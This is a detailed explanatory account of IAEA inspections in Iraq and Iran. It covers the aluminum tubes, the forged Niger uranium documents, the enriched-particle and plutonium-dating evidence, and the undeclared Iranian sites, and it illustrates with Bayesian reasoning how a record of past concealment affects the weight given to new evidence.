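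The United States rejected the declaration. On 9 December, White House spokesman Ari Fleischer cited the "wistful way" in which Iraqi generals described how close they had come to a bomb (PBS NewsHour, *Iraq Declares Itself Free of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2002). Ten days later, Secretary of State Colin Powell called the omissions a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations. Most of the examples the State Department published concerned biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its nuclear objection was that the declaration left out Iraq's efforts to buy uranium from Niger.

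That objection was circular because it assumed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. If Iraq had not, an accurate declaration would not have mentioned any such attempt. Iraq also left its attempts to buy aluminum tubes out of the nuclear volumes, although the agency understood that the section on missiles mentioned them. This was an omission only if the tubes were for a nuclear program.

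### The aluminum tubes

Between 2000 and 2002 Iraq tried and failed to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes, 81 millimeters in diameter. The US government claimed they were for centrifuge rotors. Iraq said it wanted them to make copies of an 81-millimeter artillery rocket it had imported in the 1980s.

Iraq's explanation, as given in the IAEA's January 2003 report (reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*), included details that inspectors could check. Iraq had imported 160,000 tubes in 1988 and 1989, but they had no anodized coating to protect them from corrosion, and bad storage ruined most of them. Workers salvaged about 20,000 and turned roughly 13,000 into rockets. Iraq wanted the new tubes anodized so that they would survive until it could machine them, although the coating might have looked like a sign of a more demanding use.

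Inspectors visited the rocket factories, took samples of the tubes, interviewed staff and read contracts. By late January they had confirmed that the rocket program existed, and the tubes' specifications seemed consistent with it. The tubes were not directly suitable for centrifuges, but Iraq could have modified them, so the agency assembled a team of experts in centrifuge manufacturing.

The tubes' dimensional tolerances, the small deviations from the specified size that a buyer will accept, also needed explaining. Design documents and committee minutes showed that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, the project stalled repeatedly, and successive committees changed the specifications. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as IAEA Director General, told the Security Council that the tubes were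 probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. His findings were published in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

Iraq's attempted purchases were still illegal, because Resolution 687 banned the supply of weapon components to Iraq, including parts for ordinary rockets. The secretive buying was evidence of a violation, but it could not show which of the two uses Iraq intended.

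### The letters about uranium from Niger

For months the agency could not test the uranium allegation. Iraq denied any attempt to import uranium since 1990, and in January 2003 the agency reported that it could not draw a conclusion without more specific information. Inspectors cannot investigate an alleged purchase with no date, seller or contract. Several governments then supplied documents that referred to an agreement between Niger and Iraq for uranium sales between 1999 and 2001, which allowed the agency to test the allegation.

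The agency questioned both governments, which denied any deal. Iraq thought a trip by one of its officials to Niger and other African countries in February 1999 might have started the reports. Inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of genuine correspondence from various parts of Niger's government. They concluded that the papers were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Democracy Now!, some of the names and titles in the papers did not match the people who held office at the time.

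The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General*, written that spring, called the documents forged and the specific allegations unfounded, but added that this did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium.

### What the inspections and the war established

On 7 March ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The agency withdrew its staff ten days later, ahead of the invasion. By then they had made 237 inspections, most of them unannounced, at 148 locations. They had found that much of Iraq's industry was in decline and that less than a third of the old centrifuge group still worked for its successor company. The agency estimated that it needed two or three more months to give credible assurance.

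After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country with access no inspector had ever had. The group concluded in its final report, in 2004, that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart it. It found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and it judged that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

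The declaration was still incomplete. In 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge program, handed over drawings and centrifuge parts that he had buried in his Baghdad garden after the Gulf War. The IAEA had suspected since the 1990s that Iraq was keeping such items. The drawings and parts would have helped a future program but were not evidence of an active one.

### Why a gap looks worse after a lie

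Many people doubted the 2002 declaration because of Iraq's past, which was sensible to take into account. In the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq*, UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM, cites "Iraq's history of concealment" as a reason it could not rule out some remaining capability to make VX, a nerve agent.

Inspectors also could not fully verify Iraq's nuclear declaration. Iraq declared that it had taken 32 tonnes of HMX, a high explosive usable in nuclear weapons, from a sealed stock of 228 tonnes and blended it with sulfur, mainly for quarrying by cement plants. Inspectors verified the other 196 tonnes, followed the paperwork and found traces of HMX where Iraq said it had stored the material. But they had no way to measure how much HMX had been used in past explosions.

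Bayes' rule gives the effect of such a gap on belief. It multiplies the odds of a hidden program by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the gap if there is a program divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state with a hidden program would show a gap like this 90 percent of the time, and an honest state 30 percent of the time, because honest states lose records too. The gap then multiplies the odds of a hidden program by 3. Now take two states that are both telling the truth. Analysts start with a 5 percent probability that the first, which has no record of lying, has a hidden program, and a 50 percent probability for the second, which has lied repeatedly. Inspectors search both countries and find nothing. They would miss a real program 20 percent of the time,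 so the clean result multiplies the odds by 0.2.

| Probability of a hidden program | No record of lying | Repeated lies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gap appears | 5% | 50% |
| After the gap | 14% | 75% |
| After inspections that find nothing | 3% | 38% |

The same gap adds 9 percentage points for the first state and 25 for the second. After equally clean inspections, analysts can nearly dismiss the first case, but the second still looks dangerous, even though the arithmetic is correct and both declarations are true.

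Analysts could easily overlook, however, that the 30 percent figure assumes ordinary record-keeping. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its equipment in 1991, and a state that did this would have gaps in its records even if it later became honest. If an honest state with such a past has an 80 percent chance of a gap, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The gap then raises the probability that the state is lying only from 50 to 53 percent, and the clean inspections lower it to 18 percent. Past lies justify more initial suspicion, but they also make a gap in the records weaker evidence of a new lie.

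## Iran 2003–2015: particles, dates and missing uranium

In August 2002, news media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. ElBaradei asked Iran about both sites in September and arranged a visit for October, but it did not take place until 21 February 2003. Iran then declared two uranium enrichment plants at Natanz, one a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and the other a commercial plant for more than 50,000.

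Building them without telling the agency was not in itself a breach. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), dated 6 June and the first of a series of reports with that title, explains that Iran did not have to send design information until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Iran accepted a stricter rule days after the visit.

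Iran had also broken its agreement by importing about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them. It acknowledged the import after the supplier country confirmed the sale, but argued that the total was below one "effective kilogram", an accounting unit that equals ten tonnes of natural uranium. The agency replied that this threshold applies only to advance notice and that Iran should still have reported the import.

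Iran first said that its centrifuge work had begun around 1997 and relied on published information and computer simulation. It also said that its engineers had tested rotors, but never with uranium, and that Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop belonging to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), had only made parts.

Centrifuges run on uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when gently heated. Iran denied having used any, but centrifuge specialists sent by the IAEA in June 2003 didn't believe this. They recognized the machines at Natanz as an early European design and judged that nobody could have got that far without running the gas through them. In August, Iran changed its story. It now said that the program had begun in 1985 and that drawings had come through a foreign intermediary around 1987, but it still denied having used any gas.

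### Kalaye Electric

The IAEA first asked to visit Kalaye Electric and take environmental samples there in February 2003. Iran declined, saying that it had to allow this only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not signed. The agency accepted that states did not have to declare factories for centrifuge parts, and based its request on Iran's promise of transparency.

In March inspectors saw part of the site, but officials kept one building closed, claiming it was a store and they had no keys. In May inspectors saw the whole workshop, but Iran did not let them take samples until August. By then the premises had changed considerably, and officials said they were turning a store into a laboratory.

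In its November 2004 report, the IAEA called the renovation an attempt to prevent detection of the use of nuclear material. Iran had also dismantled the test equipment and moved it to Pars Trash, another AEOI company in Tehran. In early October 2003, officials told inspectors that they had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges, but at the end of the month they showed them the machines at Natanz.

The renovation did not remove all the evidence. In September the agency told Iran that the samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in its declared inventory. A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, so removing every one from a building is hard. But inspectors could no longer see and sample the equipment in place, which would have helped them link the particles to particular machines.

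Inspectors also found highly enriched particles in samples they had taken from the Natanz pilot plant before any uranium officially entered it. In August Iran said that these had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. If so, the particles alone could not refute Iran's denial that it had ever put uranium gas in a centrifuge. But the explanation meant that Iran could no longer claim to have developed its centrifuges alone.

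On 21 October Iran acknowledged in a letter to ElBaradei that it had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002, reaching 1.2 percent uranium-235, so its original statement had been false. By then the IAEA also had evidence from the gas.

### The missing hexafluoride

Iran imported about 1,005 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride in 1991, in one large cylinder and two small ones. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that one of the small cylinders was lighter than declared, and the two together turned out to be 1.9 kilograms short. The shortage was 0.2 percent of the shipment and contained about 9 grams of uranium-235, far too little for a weapon. Inspectors could detect it because the material was in separate containers that they could weigh. In a processing plant, a difference that small could easily be measurement error.

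Iran blamed the missing uranium on leaking valves. In April officials added that they had noticed the leaks only a year before, and by August they were also blaming the heat, because the cylinders had been stored where summer temperatures reached 55°C. The heat mattered to this explanation because uranium hexafluoride vapor reaches atmospheric pressure only at about 56°C. In a cooler room, the pressure inside a cylinder is lower than outside, so a bad valve mainly lets air in.

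Samples from the storage room, under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor, contained traces of uranium hexafluoride, which seemed to support Iran's claim that the missing gas had leaked through valves. The IAEA still considered the leak "not technically credible", according to its February 2004 report. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the gas in the tests at Kalaye, and that officials had blamed the valves to conceal this.

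This left the traces under the roof unexplained. Iran later suggested they came from different bottles, filled with hexafluoride that its own laboratories had made in the early 1990s. The IAEA found this implausible too, but said it could not pursue the matter without new information. Inspectors can therefore find traces where a false story predicts them and never learn how they got there.

Iran had also hidden material by reporting it as lost. In 1998 it reported that 13.1 kilograms of depleted uranium dioxide had been lost during fuel research. In July 2003 laboratory results from waste samples showed depleted uranium tetrafluoride, a compound that Iran said it had never produced. Iran then admitted making it from some of the "lost" material, and in October it said that another 6.9 kilograms of that material had been used in plutonium experiments. Reporting material as a process loss is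 a convenient way to hide it because inspectors have nothing to weigh. Inspectors discovered this false loss because the uranium was depleted, while the material that Iran said it had used in the experiments was natural.

### Where the enriched particles came from

Iran's admission explained the missing gas but not the highly enriched uranium. Tests that reached 1.2 percent enrichment could not have produced particles containing 36, 54 or 70 percent uranium-235. Iran might have enriched uranium elsewhere or secretly imported enriched uranium, or the particles might have arrived on used parts, as Iran claimed.

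To compare particles with a suspected source, a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. The share of uranium-235 gives the enrichment. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature but forms in reactors when uranium-235 captures a neutron without splitting, so a raised level suggests that an enrichment plant used uranium recovered from spent fuel as feed. Two plants can therefore both enrich uranium to 54 percent and still leave particles with different amounts of uranium-236. If the particles match samples from a foreign plant, that plant is a plausible source; otherwise, investigators have to look for another.

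A similar comparison had already supported Iran's explanation for a smaller discrepancy. Inspectors had found particles of depleted uranium, which was not in Iran's declared inventory, in shielded cells in Tehran. Iran suggested that the particles came from imported containers with radiation shielding. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, the agency compared the particles with environmental samples from the countries concerned and concluded that the containers could be the source.

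The centrifuge parts were harder to trace. By November 2004 the agency had taken about 300 samples. The left column of the table lists some of its findings, and the other columns show how well each explanation fits them.

| Finding | If the dust came on imported parts | If Iran had enriched the uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium on imported parts and on rotors built from them | Expected | Possible, if Iran had used the parts for this |
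| Enrichments up to about 70 percent at Kalaye, with practically no depleted uranium | Fits parts from the high-enrichment end of a foreign plant | Hard to explain if Iran started with natural uranium |
| Mainly low-enriched uranium on parts made in Iran | Needs another step, such as contact with shared equipment | Fits tests with low-enriched uranium |
| 36 percent uranium concentrated in one room at Kalaye | Hard to explain, as imported parts had only negligible traces | Possible, though Iran might also have imported the material |

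The lack of depleted uranium in the dust is strong evidence for Iran's account. A plant that leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste needs about 131 kilograms of natural uranium to make 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 54 percent, and the other 130 kilograms become depleted uranium. Some of that should have ended up in the dust. The evidence is weaker if Iran started with enriched uranium from abroad.

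Contamination can also spread from imported parts to locally made ones. Suppose a foreign plant runs a centrifuge on enriched uranium gas and later sells the centrifuge. When the buyer balances its rotor, uranium dust gets on the balancing machine and then on the next rotor, which was made locally. Both rotors now carry foreign uranium, and particle analysis cannot show that the second one never held any gas. The IAEA thought it possible that quality-control equipment had contaminated Iran's own parts this way.

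Imported parts explained the 36 percent particles less well. In February 2004 the agency said the contamination in that one room suggested "more than just trace quantities", and noted that uranium at this enrichment is typical of the fuel for certain research reactors outside Iran. Information from the country that had supplied most of the parts also indicated that not all the highly enriched particles came from there.

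The IAEA's reports did not name that country, but the Los Angeles Times (2004) identified it as Pakistan and said the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched there. According to Dawn, Abdul Qadeer Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's bomb, had admitted running a black-market network that supplied Iran. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (*Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*) that Pakistan at first refused to provide samples of its weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA wanted to take its own samples at the source so that it would not have to rely on a supplier's figures.

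In November 2004 the agency concluded that the data "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's statement about the origin of much of the contamination. It continued to investigate undeclared enrichment, undeclared uranium imports and equipment from other suppliers as other possible sources. So Iran was probably telling the truth about most of the highly enriched uranium, the most alarming substance inspectors had found, even though it had lied about the tests, the valves and the age of its program.

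### Plutonium that was too young

In the October 2003 letter, Iran also disclosed plutonium experiments. It said that between 1988 and 1992 scientists had irradiated about 7 kilograms of uranium dioxide in the Tehran Research Reactor and separated plutonium from 3 kilograms of it to learn the chemistry. On 8 November inspectors sampled the plutonium solution, which was in two small bottles. One had leaked all its contents into the outer container.

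Iran estimated that the solution had originally held about 200 micrograms of plutonium. The IAEA calculated from the declared irradiation that it should have held about 100 milligrams, 500 times as much. In May 2004 Iran accepted the agency's figure after correcting its irradiation data and an equation. Iran's low estimate could well have been an honest mistake, and even the higher amount was only 1/80,000 of a significant quantity.

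The plutonium from a glove box that Iran said it had used in the work did not match the plutonium in the bottles. The glove-box plutonium had a larger share of plutonium-240, and the samples contained too much americium-241. Iran again blamed contamination, which was a reasonable explanation. It said scientists had used the glove box in the early 1980s for work on smoke detectors, which contain americium, and had moved it to the plutonium building in 1990 for training.

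A bigger problem was that the plutonium in the bottles seemed younger than Iran said. Stray americium would have made it look older. In August 2004 Iran repeated that it had finished the work in 1993, a year later than it had first said, and had separated no plutonium since. Inspectors took new samples in September, and the preliminary results again indicated that Iran could have separated plutonium after 1993.

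The possible dates were far enough apart to distinguish with the americium method used on North Korea's plutonium. In September 2004, a solution last purified in 1993 would have contained about 0.70 atoms of americium-241 for each atom of plutonium-241, compared with about 0.34 if it was last purified in 1998.

In June 2005 Dawn reported, citing a draft statement to the IAEA's Board, that Iran had admitted to purifying plutonium in 1998. Electricity Forum's *Iran used plutonium longer than admitted* mentions another experiment in 1995. Dating shows when plutonium was last purified, so the plutonium's young age did not necessarily mean that Iran had extracted more from irradiated uranium after 1993. But Iran's statement that the experiments had ended that year was untrue. A diplomat close to the IAEA told reporters that the agency now wanted to know whether Iran was still processing plutonium.

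### The "complete" declaration of October 2003

The letter of 21 October was meant to end such corrections. Iran said it gave the "full scope of Iranian nuclear activities" and a "complete centrifuge R&D chronology". In it, Iran acknowledged a laser enrichment program that it had denied that spring. The IAEA's analysis supported some of the new information. Iran declared that its last laser experiments had reached 0.8 percent uranium-235, and the IAEA measured 0.99 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.24.

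All the centrifuges Iran had declared were P-1s, an early type. Interviews with former Iranian officials and inspections in other countries led the agency to suspect that Iran also had drawings of the P-2, which can spin faster because its rotor is made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Libya, which had bought much of its technology from the same suppliers, was under investigation at the same time.

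When the IAEA asked about this in January 2004, Iran acknowledged that it had received P-2 drawings in 1994. A private company in Tehran, under contract to the AEOI, had built seven rotors to a modified design and tested them mechanically without uranium.

Iran gave several reasons for leaving its P-2 work out of the letter. Officials first said they had overlooked it under time pressure. In February they said that the letter had not specifically mentioned the P-1 either, that it was meant only to correct failures to report under the safeguards agreement, and that Iran had to declare P-2 work only under the Additional Protocol. Hassan Rohani, the head of Iran's nuclear negotiations, said that Iran had only been doing research, according to IRNA's *Iran Says it was Not Necessary to Give Full Report to IAEA* (2004).

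The legal argument had some merit, because ordinary safeguards agreements cover nuclear material and these rotors had apparently never held any. But Iran had chosen to call the chronology complete, and the letter included details of the P-1. It is also hard to believe that officials forgot the P-2, because after June 2003 the AEOI had ordered the equipment moved to Pars Trash, where it was also hiding the P-1 machines from Kalaye. In March 2004 the IAEA's Board "deplored" the omission.

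Two questions about the P-2 remained. The contractor had asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 magnets, enough for 2,000 centrifuges at two per machine and far more than a project with seven rotors seemed to need. He said he had also hinted at much larger orders to get a good price. Iran also claimed that it did nothing with the drawings from about 1995 until 2002 because it was short of staff and busy with the P-1. The agency was not satisfied, partly because the contractor had redesigned the rotor soon after he first saw the drawings. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that in September 2005 the agency still had little information about those years.

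### Parchin and the assessment of December 2015

These contradictions showed that Iran had concealed enrichment and plutonium work, but not why. In November 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the undeclared activities were part of a weapons program. But it warned that, given Iran's record of concealment, the agency would need time to conclude that the country's nuclear program was peaceful.

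Eight years later, in November 2011, the agency published such evidence in an annex to a report. The annex covered twelve subjects, including detonators, computer models of a nuclear explosion and work on fitting a warhead to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* describes how the inquiry made little progress until November 2013, when Iran and the agency agreed to settle the open questions step by step. Iran completed the first two sets of actions on time, but only three of the next five actions by the end of August 2014. In July 2015 the two sides replaced this arrangement with a new timetable for answering the agency's questions. The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers that month, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, could not take effect until the investigation was closed.

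One of the questions concerned a building at Parchin, a military site. The IAEA suspected that Iran had used an explosive chamber there for hydrodynamic experiments, which test how materials behave when explosives compress them, as in an implosion weapon. After the agency asked for access in 2012, Iran did extensive construction and renovation at the site. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, visited the site in September 2015, and the agency's laboratories analyzed environmental samples from it.

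Iran said the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples showed no sign of long-term chemical storage, but they did contain "chemically man-made particles of uranium". The IAEA concluded that neither the samples nor the satellite images supported Iran's explanation, and that the building work had impeded its investigation. It did not reach a definite conclusion about what had happened in the building. The particles showed that processed uranium had been present, which fits an explosives test but doesn't prove one. As at Kalaye, the building work could have destroyed the evidence needed to tell whether a test took place.

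The final assessment, released on 2 December 2015, found that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device. Some work continued afterward without a coordinated program, including computer modeling between 2005 and 2009. None of it went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material to such work.

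Some of the IAEA's findings favored Iran. The agency decided that Iran's account of the Gchine uranium mine was consistent with the evidence, and that some signs of work on a neutron source were weaker than it had thought. Iran said that it had developed a special type of detonator for safety reasons after accidents with explosives, but the agency found parts of this explanation inconsistent and unrelated to the period in question. Iran refused to discuss its hydrodynamic modeling, saying that it was for conventional weapons and none of the IAEA's business.

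The assessment also said that any nuclear material available to the weapons effort would have been within the uncertainties of nuclear accounting. The accounting therefore could not rule out that the effort had small amounts of material.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, disputed the central finding, saying that Iran's studies of dual-use technologies, which have nuclear and other applications, had always been for civilian or conventional military purposes. Many of the individual items do have such uses, but the agency based its case more on the combination of work on detonators, modeling and a missile's re-entry vehicle, within an organization suited to coordinating it.

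On 15 December the Board voted unanimously to close the investigation into Iran's past weapons work. This removed an obstacle to the nuclear deal, under which inspectors would monitor what Iran did next. The vote did not mean that the Board accepted Iran's explanations. The IAEA had said that Iran did not answer all its questions in full, and its negative finding on Parchin still stood. The vote also left open whether Iran had declared all the nuclear material it had used in those years. The IAEA took up that question in 2018, after Israel gave it documents from an Iranian archive.

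## Iran 2018–2026: the archive and the undeclared sites

On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had broken into a warehouse in Tehran that January and taken records of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. He said they took 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on compact discs. Israel shared the material with the IAEA and with friendly governments. American and British officials compared it with documents they already had and told reporters they thought it was genuine. Some journalists and a group from Harvard University's Belfer Center also saw parts of the archive that Israel had chosen.

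Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA has the entire archive. They wrote it for the Institute for Science and International Security, which argues for a harder line on Iran.

Iran calls the documents forgeries. In June 2025, its mission in Vienna wrote of "false and fabricated documents" in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and objected that they came from an enemy that had sabotaged Iranian sites and assassinated Iranian scientists. Israel did have a motive to exaggerate. Forged evidence also had a precedent in the letters about uranium from Niger, which the IAEA exposed as forgeries in 2003. A large archive is much harder to forge than a few letters, but someone could still add false pages to a genuine archive.

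The IAEA may use information from third parties, which it checks against the state's own reports and inspection results. The archive could therefore give inspectors places and dates to investigate. But a document alone could not establish that a building had contained uranium, and Iran was unlikely to accept one from Israel as proof.

The agency also had ground-level photographs of two sites, Varamin and Marivan. Analysts matched the photographs with commercial satellite images, partly by the shapes of mountains, and inspectors later compared them with what they saw there. These comparisons are good evidence that the photographs show the two sites, but much weaker evidence of what the equipment in them was for.

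### Four locations

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which Grossi sent to the Board on 31 May, describes the results. It covers four locations, none of which Iran had declared.

| Location | What Iran did there, according to the IAEA | When Iran cleared the site | When inspectors came | Uranium in their samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment until 2018 | July 2018 to February 2019 | 22 February 2019 | Natural, and low-enriched up to 18 percent |
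| Varamin | Processed uranium in a pilot plant, 1999–2003 | January to May 2004 | 28 September 2020 | Natural |
| Marivan | Tested explosives, 2003 | July to December 2019; a bunker by January 2021 | 27 August 2020 | Depleted |
| Lavisan-Shian | Made neutron sources for explosive tests, 2003 | December 2003 to March 2004 | 28 June 2004 | No samples in this investigation |

The clearing dates come from the agency, and Iran denies that it cleaned any of the sites to hide evidence. "Natural" describes only the isotopes, and the inspectors called the particles man-made because people had processed the uranium.

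### Turquzabad

In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. The IAEA began monitoring the site by satellite, but at first it could not confirm the claim, so it did not raise the matter with Iran. In early November the images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. The agency first questioned Iran about the site in January 2019. Iran replied that the site held no undeclared material and that no undeclared activities had taken place there.

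The samples inspectors took the next month contained natural uranium that seemed to come from conversion, the chemical processing that turns uranium ore concentrate into other compounds, including the gas used in centrifuges. Later analysis also found particles of low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236.

Iran said Turquzabad was a scrapyard. It suggested that a piece of equipment from its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan might have ended up there after the uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas sold it. This explanation was specific enough to test, so inspectors carried out checks at the sites Iran had named. The uranium particles from Turquzabad lacked impurities that are common at Bandar Abbas, and the agency rejected the explanation.

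In March 2022 Iran said it had ruled out every explanation for the uranium at the site except sabotage. Inspectors asked whether the site's many security cameras had recorded any saboteurs. Iran replied that it had installed the cameras only after the publicity of 27 September 2018. The agency said photographs, including some in Iranian media, showed cameras there earlier, but Iran's Permanent Mission denied that any such photographs existed. In May 2025 Iran accused a network of Iranians and foreigners of planting the uranium, and presented official papers, Western media reports and the printed text of two emails as evidence.

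Sabotage is physically possible, since a handful of dust contains an enormous number of particles. The IAEA's best argument against it is that the contamination was, in its view, heavy and widespread enough to show that nuclear material had been at the site. A saboteur would have had to scatter a lot of uranium, of several types, in a yard that Iran was using.

The agency also wanted to know what had happened to the shipping containers at Turquzabad. Satellite images showed containers arriving and leaving between 2010 and 2018. Iran said workers had cut them all up for scrap, and in April 2025 it showed inspectors a video of how quickly this could be done. It also invited them to visit the smelter. The agency was willing to go but pointed out that a visit would not explain the uranium or locate the containers' contents. It thinks some containers may have left intact in 2018.

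The IAEA has no assessment of where the particles enriched to as much as 18 percent came from, and Iran has only its theory of sabotage.

### Varamin

The IAEA believes that Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium ore and converting it to uranium oxide, and that it may also have made small amounts of uranium tetrafluoride and hexafluoride. Staff emptied the plant around the end of 2003, and most of the buildings were gone by May 2004. Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan in January 2020 but relented that August, after Grossi traveled to Tehran.

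The agency says that 13 containers left the site when the plant closed, and that the staff regarded five as essential and eight as non-essential. One of the essential containers held small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The agency believes that these containers ended up at Turquzabad. The agency must have learned about the sorting from documents or a witness, because inspectors who came 16 years later could not have learned this from dust samples.

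Iran said that the site had produced sodium sulfate, an ordinary industrial chemical, until 2004, when production stopped being profitable. The IAEA found no support for this in its samples or in satellite images. Iran replied that not finding the chemical doesn't prove it was never made there. That is a fair point, especially as sodium sulfate dissolves in water and the site had been exposed to 16 years of rain. But a sodium sulfate plant would not leave particles of processed uranium, so Iran had to blame sabotage at Varamin as well.

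Iran also objected that the agency relied on a single poor satellite image to trace the containers to Turquzabad and had never asked about the cylinders. The IAEA says samples from both sites support the connection. Natural uranium has nearly the same share of uranium-235 everywhere, so a match in that share would prove little unless the particles also shared unusual impurities or other isotopes.

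### Marivan

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, consisted of an explosives test area and some support buildings. According to the IAEA, Iran carried out several explosive tests there in 2003, four of them with full-size hemispherical implosion systems. On 15 April that year it also tested blast shielding for neutron detectors that it planned to use in later tests. The agency does not know whether those later tests took place. Albright and colleagues interpret the work as preparation for a "cold test", in which engineers explode a complete weapon with a core of natural or depleted uranium instead of highly enriched uranium.

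Demolition of the support buildings began in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. On 17 July the agency asked Iran to stop, but the demolition continued. When inspectors arrived the next year, they could not enter the control bunker in the test area, which was later demolished. Iran said scavengers had damaged the support buildings to get the iron. It also said that all the debris was still there when inspectors came, and that a senior IAEA official had agreed this was not a clean-up.

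The samples from the support area contained depleted uranium. Iran suggested that another country had left it there while running a mine in the 1960s and 1970s. Ore contains natural uranium, so the mine's operators would have had to bring in something containing depleted uranium. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran's account also included a chemical laboratory. That makes the account more plausible, because many uranium compounds sold to laboratories are depleted. The IAEA called the explanation "possible" and had no further questions about Marivan by May 2023.

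This settled less than Iran claims. The agency stopped asking about the particles but did not change its assessment of the explosive tests. It insists that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved". Iran said that the bunker had protected bomb-disposal crews while they destroyed old munitions. The agency replied that crews at a large outdoor range don't need a bunker, because they can stand far enough away. The evidence for the tests consists largely of photographs and other information that Iran rejects. When the Board later listed places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material, it named the other three sites but not Marivan.

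### Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, had housed a physics center linked to the military. Iran had torn down the buildings by the time inspectors visited in June 2004, and said the city needed the land for an expressway. When the agency took up the site again in 2019, it decided that another visit would be useless after so much clearing and leveling.

The new investigation began with signs that someone in Iran had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003. The agency only later identified the place as Lavisan-Shian. It concluded that the metal went into explosively driven neutron sources, which are initiators that an implosion's shock wave sets off. Iran tested these sources at least twice, on 15 February and 3 July 2003, inside scaled implosion systems. Albright and colleagues say that some of the tests took place in the explosive chamber at Parchin.

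Iran did not answer questions about the disc and said the agency had never shown it any supporting documents. Inspectors searched for the disc in 2020 and 2021 among the declared material at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. They could not find it, but it might have been melted and recast. In March 2022 the agency stopped treating the question as outstanding because it had run out of ways to pursue it.

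### The uranium that was not in the waste

Iran made uranium metal in experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory between 1995 and 2000, but declared the experiments only in 2003. The IAEA believes these experiments were the source of about 10 kilograms of metal at Lavisan-Shian. It compared analyses of the material from information it had obtained with analyses that Iran supplied in 2003, and it found physical similarities in pictures and videos.

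If metal had left the laboratory without being recorded, the material balance should have shown a shortfall. Inspectors could not check this in 2003 because much of the uranium was in solid waste, which is hard to measure, so they had to use Iran's own figures. A recalculation in 2014 found a gap, but it was within the measurement uncertainty.

Iran then sent the waste and metal to Isfahan in March 2022, declaring 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium, and dissolved it all while the IAEA watched. This made a much better measurement possible, because uranium is far easier to measure in a well-mixed solution than in assorted lumps of waste.

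The solution contained extra uranium that had not come from the laboratory. Inspectors could tell because nearly all the laboratory's metal came from one foreign shipment of uranium tetrafluoride with an unusual share of uranium-236. The extra uranium contained none, so it diluted the mixture:

uranium from the laboratory = uranium in the solution × (uranium-236 share in the solution ÷ uranium-236 share in the laboratory's material)

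To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state declares 300 kilograms of uranium and the tank contains exactly that much, but the uranium-236 share is 10 percent lower than it should be. Only 270 kilograms can have come from the laboratory, so the other 30 came from elsewhere, and 30 kilograms of the declared uranium are missing even though the total is correct.

Iran said that the extra uranium was residue from earlier use of the tank, which it called common at Isfahan. That may well be true, but inspectors have to subtract the extra uranium wherever it came from, and what remains is less than Iran declared.

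Iran also argued that nothing could be missing from the laboratory because the IAEA had kept the material under seal since 2003. The agency concluded from the seals that the shortage must already have existed when Iran made its declaration, since nobody could have removed anything after 2003.

In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts for Isfahan, but that October it withdrew the correction. Iran may have made an honest mistake, since it had to estimate the uranium in the waste in 2003 and could have guessed too high. But if so, it has not credibly explained where the rest of the uranium went. The agency calculates that the gap is well beyond measurement error and infers that Iran had more than the 10 kilograms of metal the agency had linked to Lavisan-Shian.

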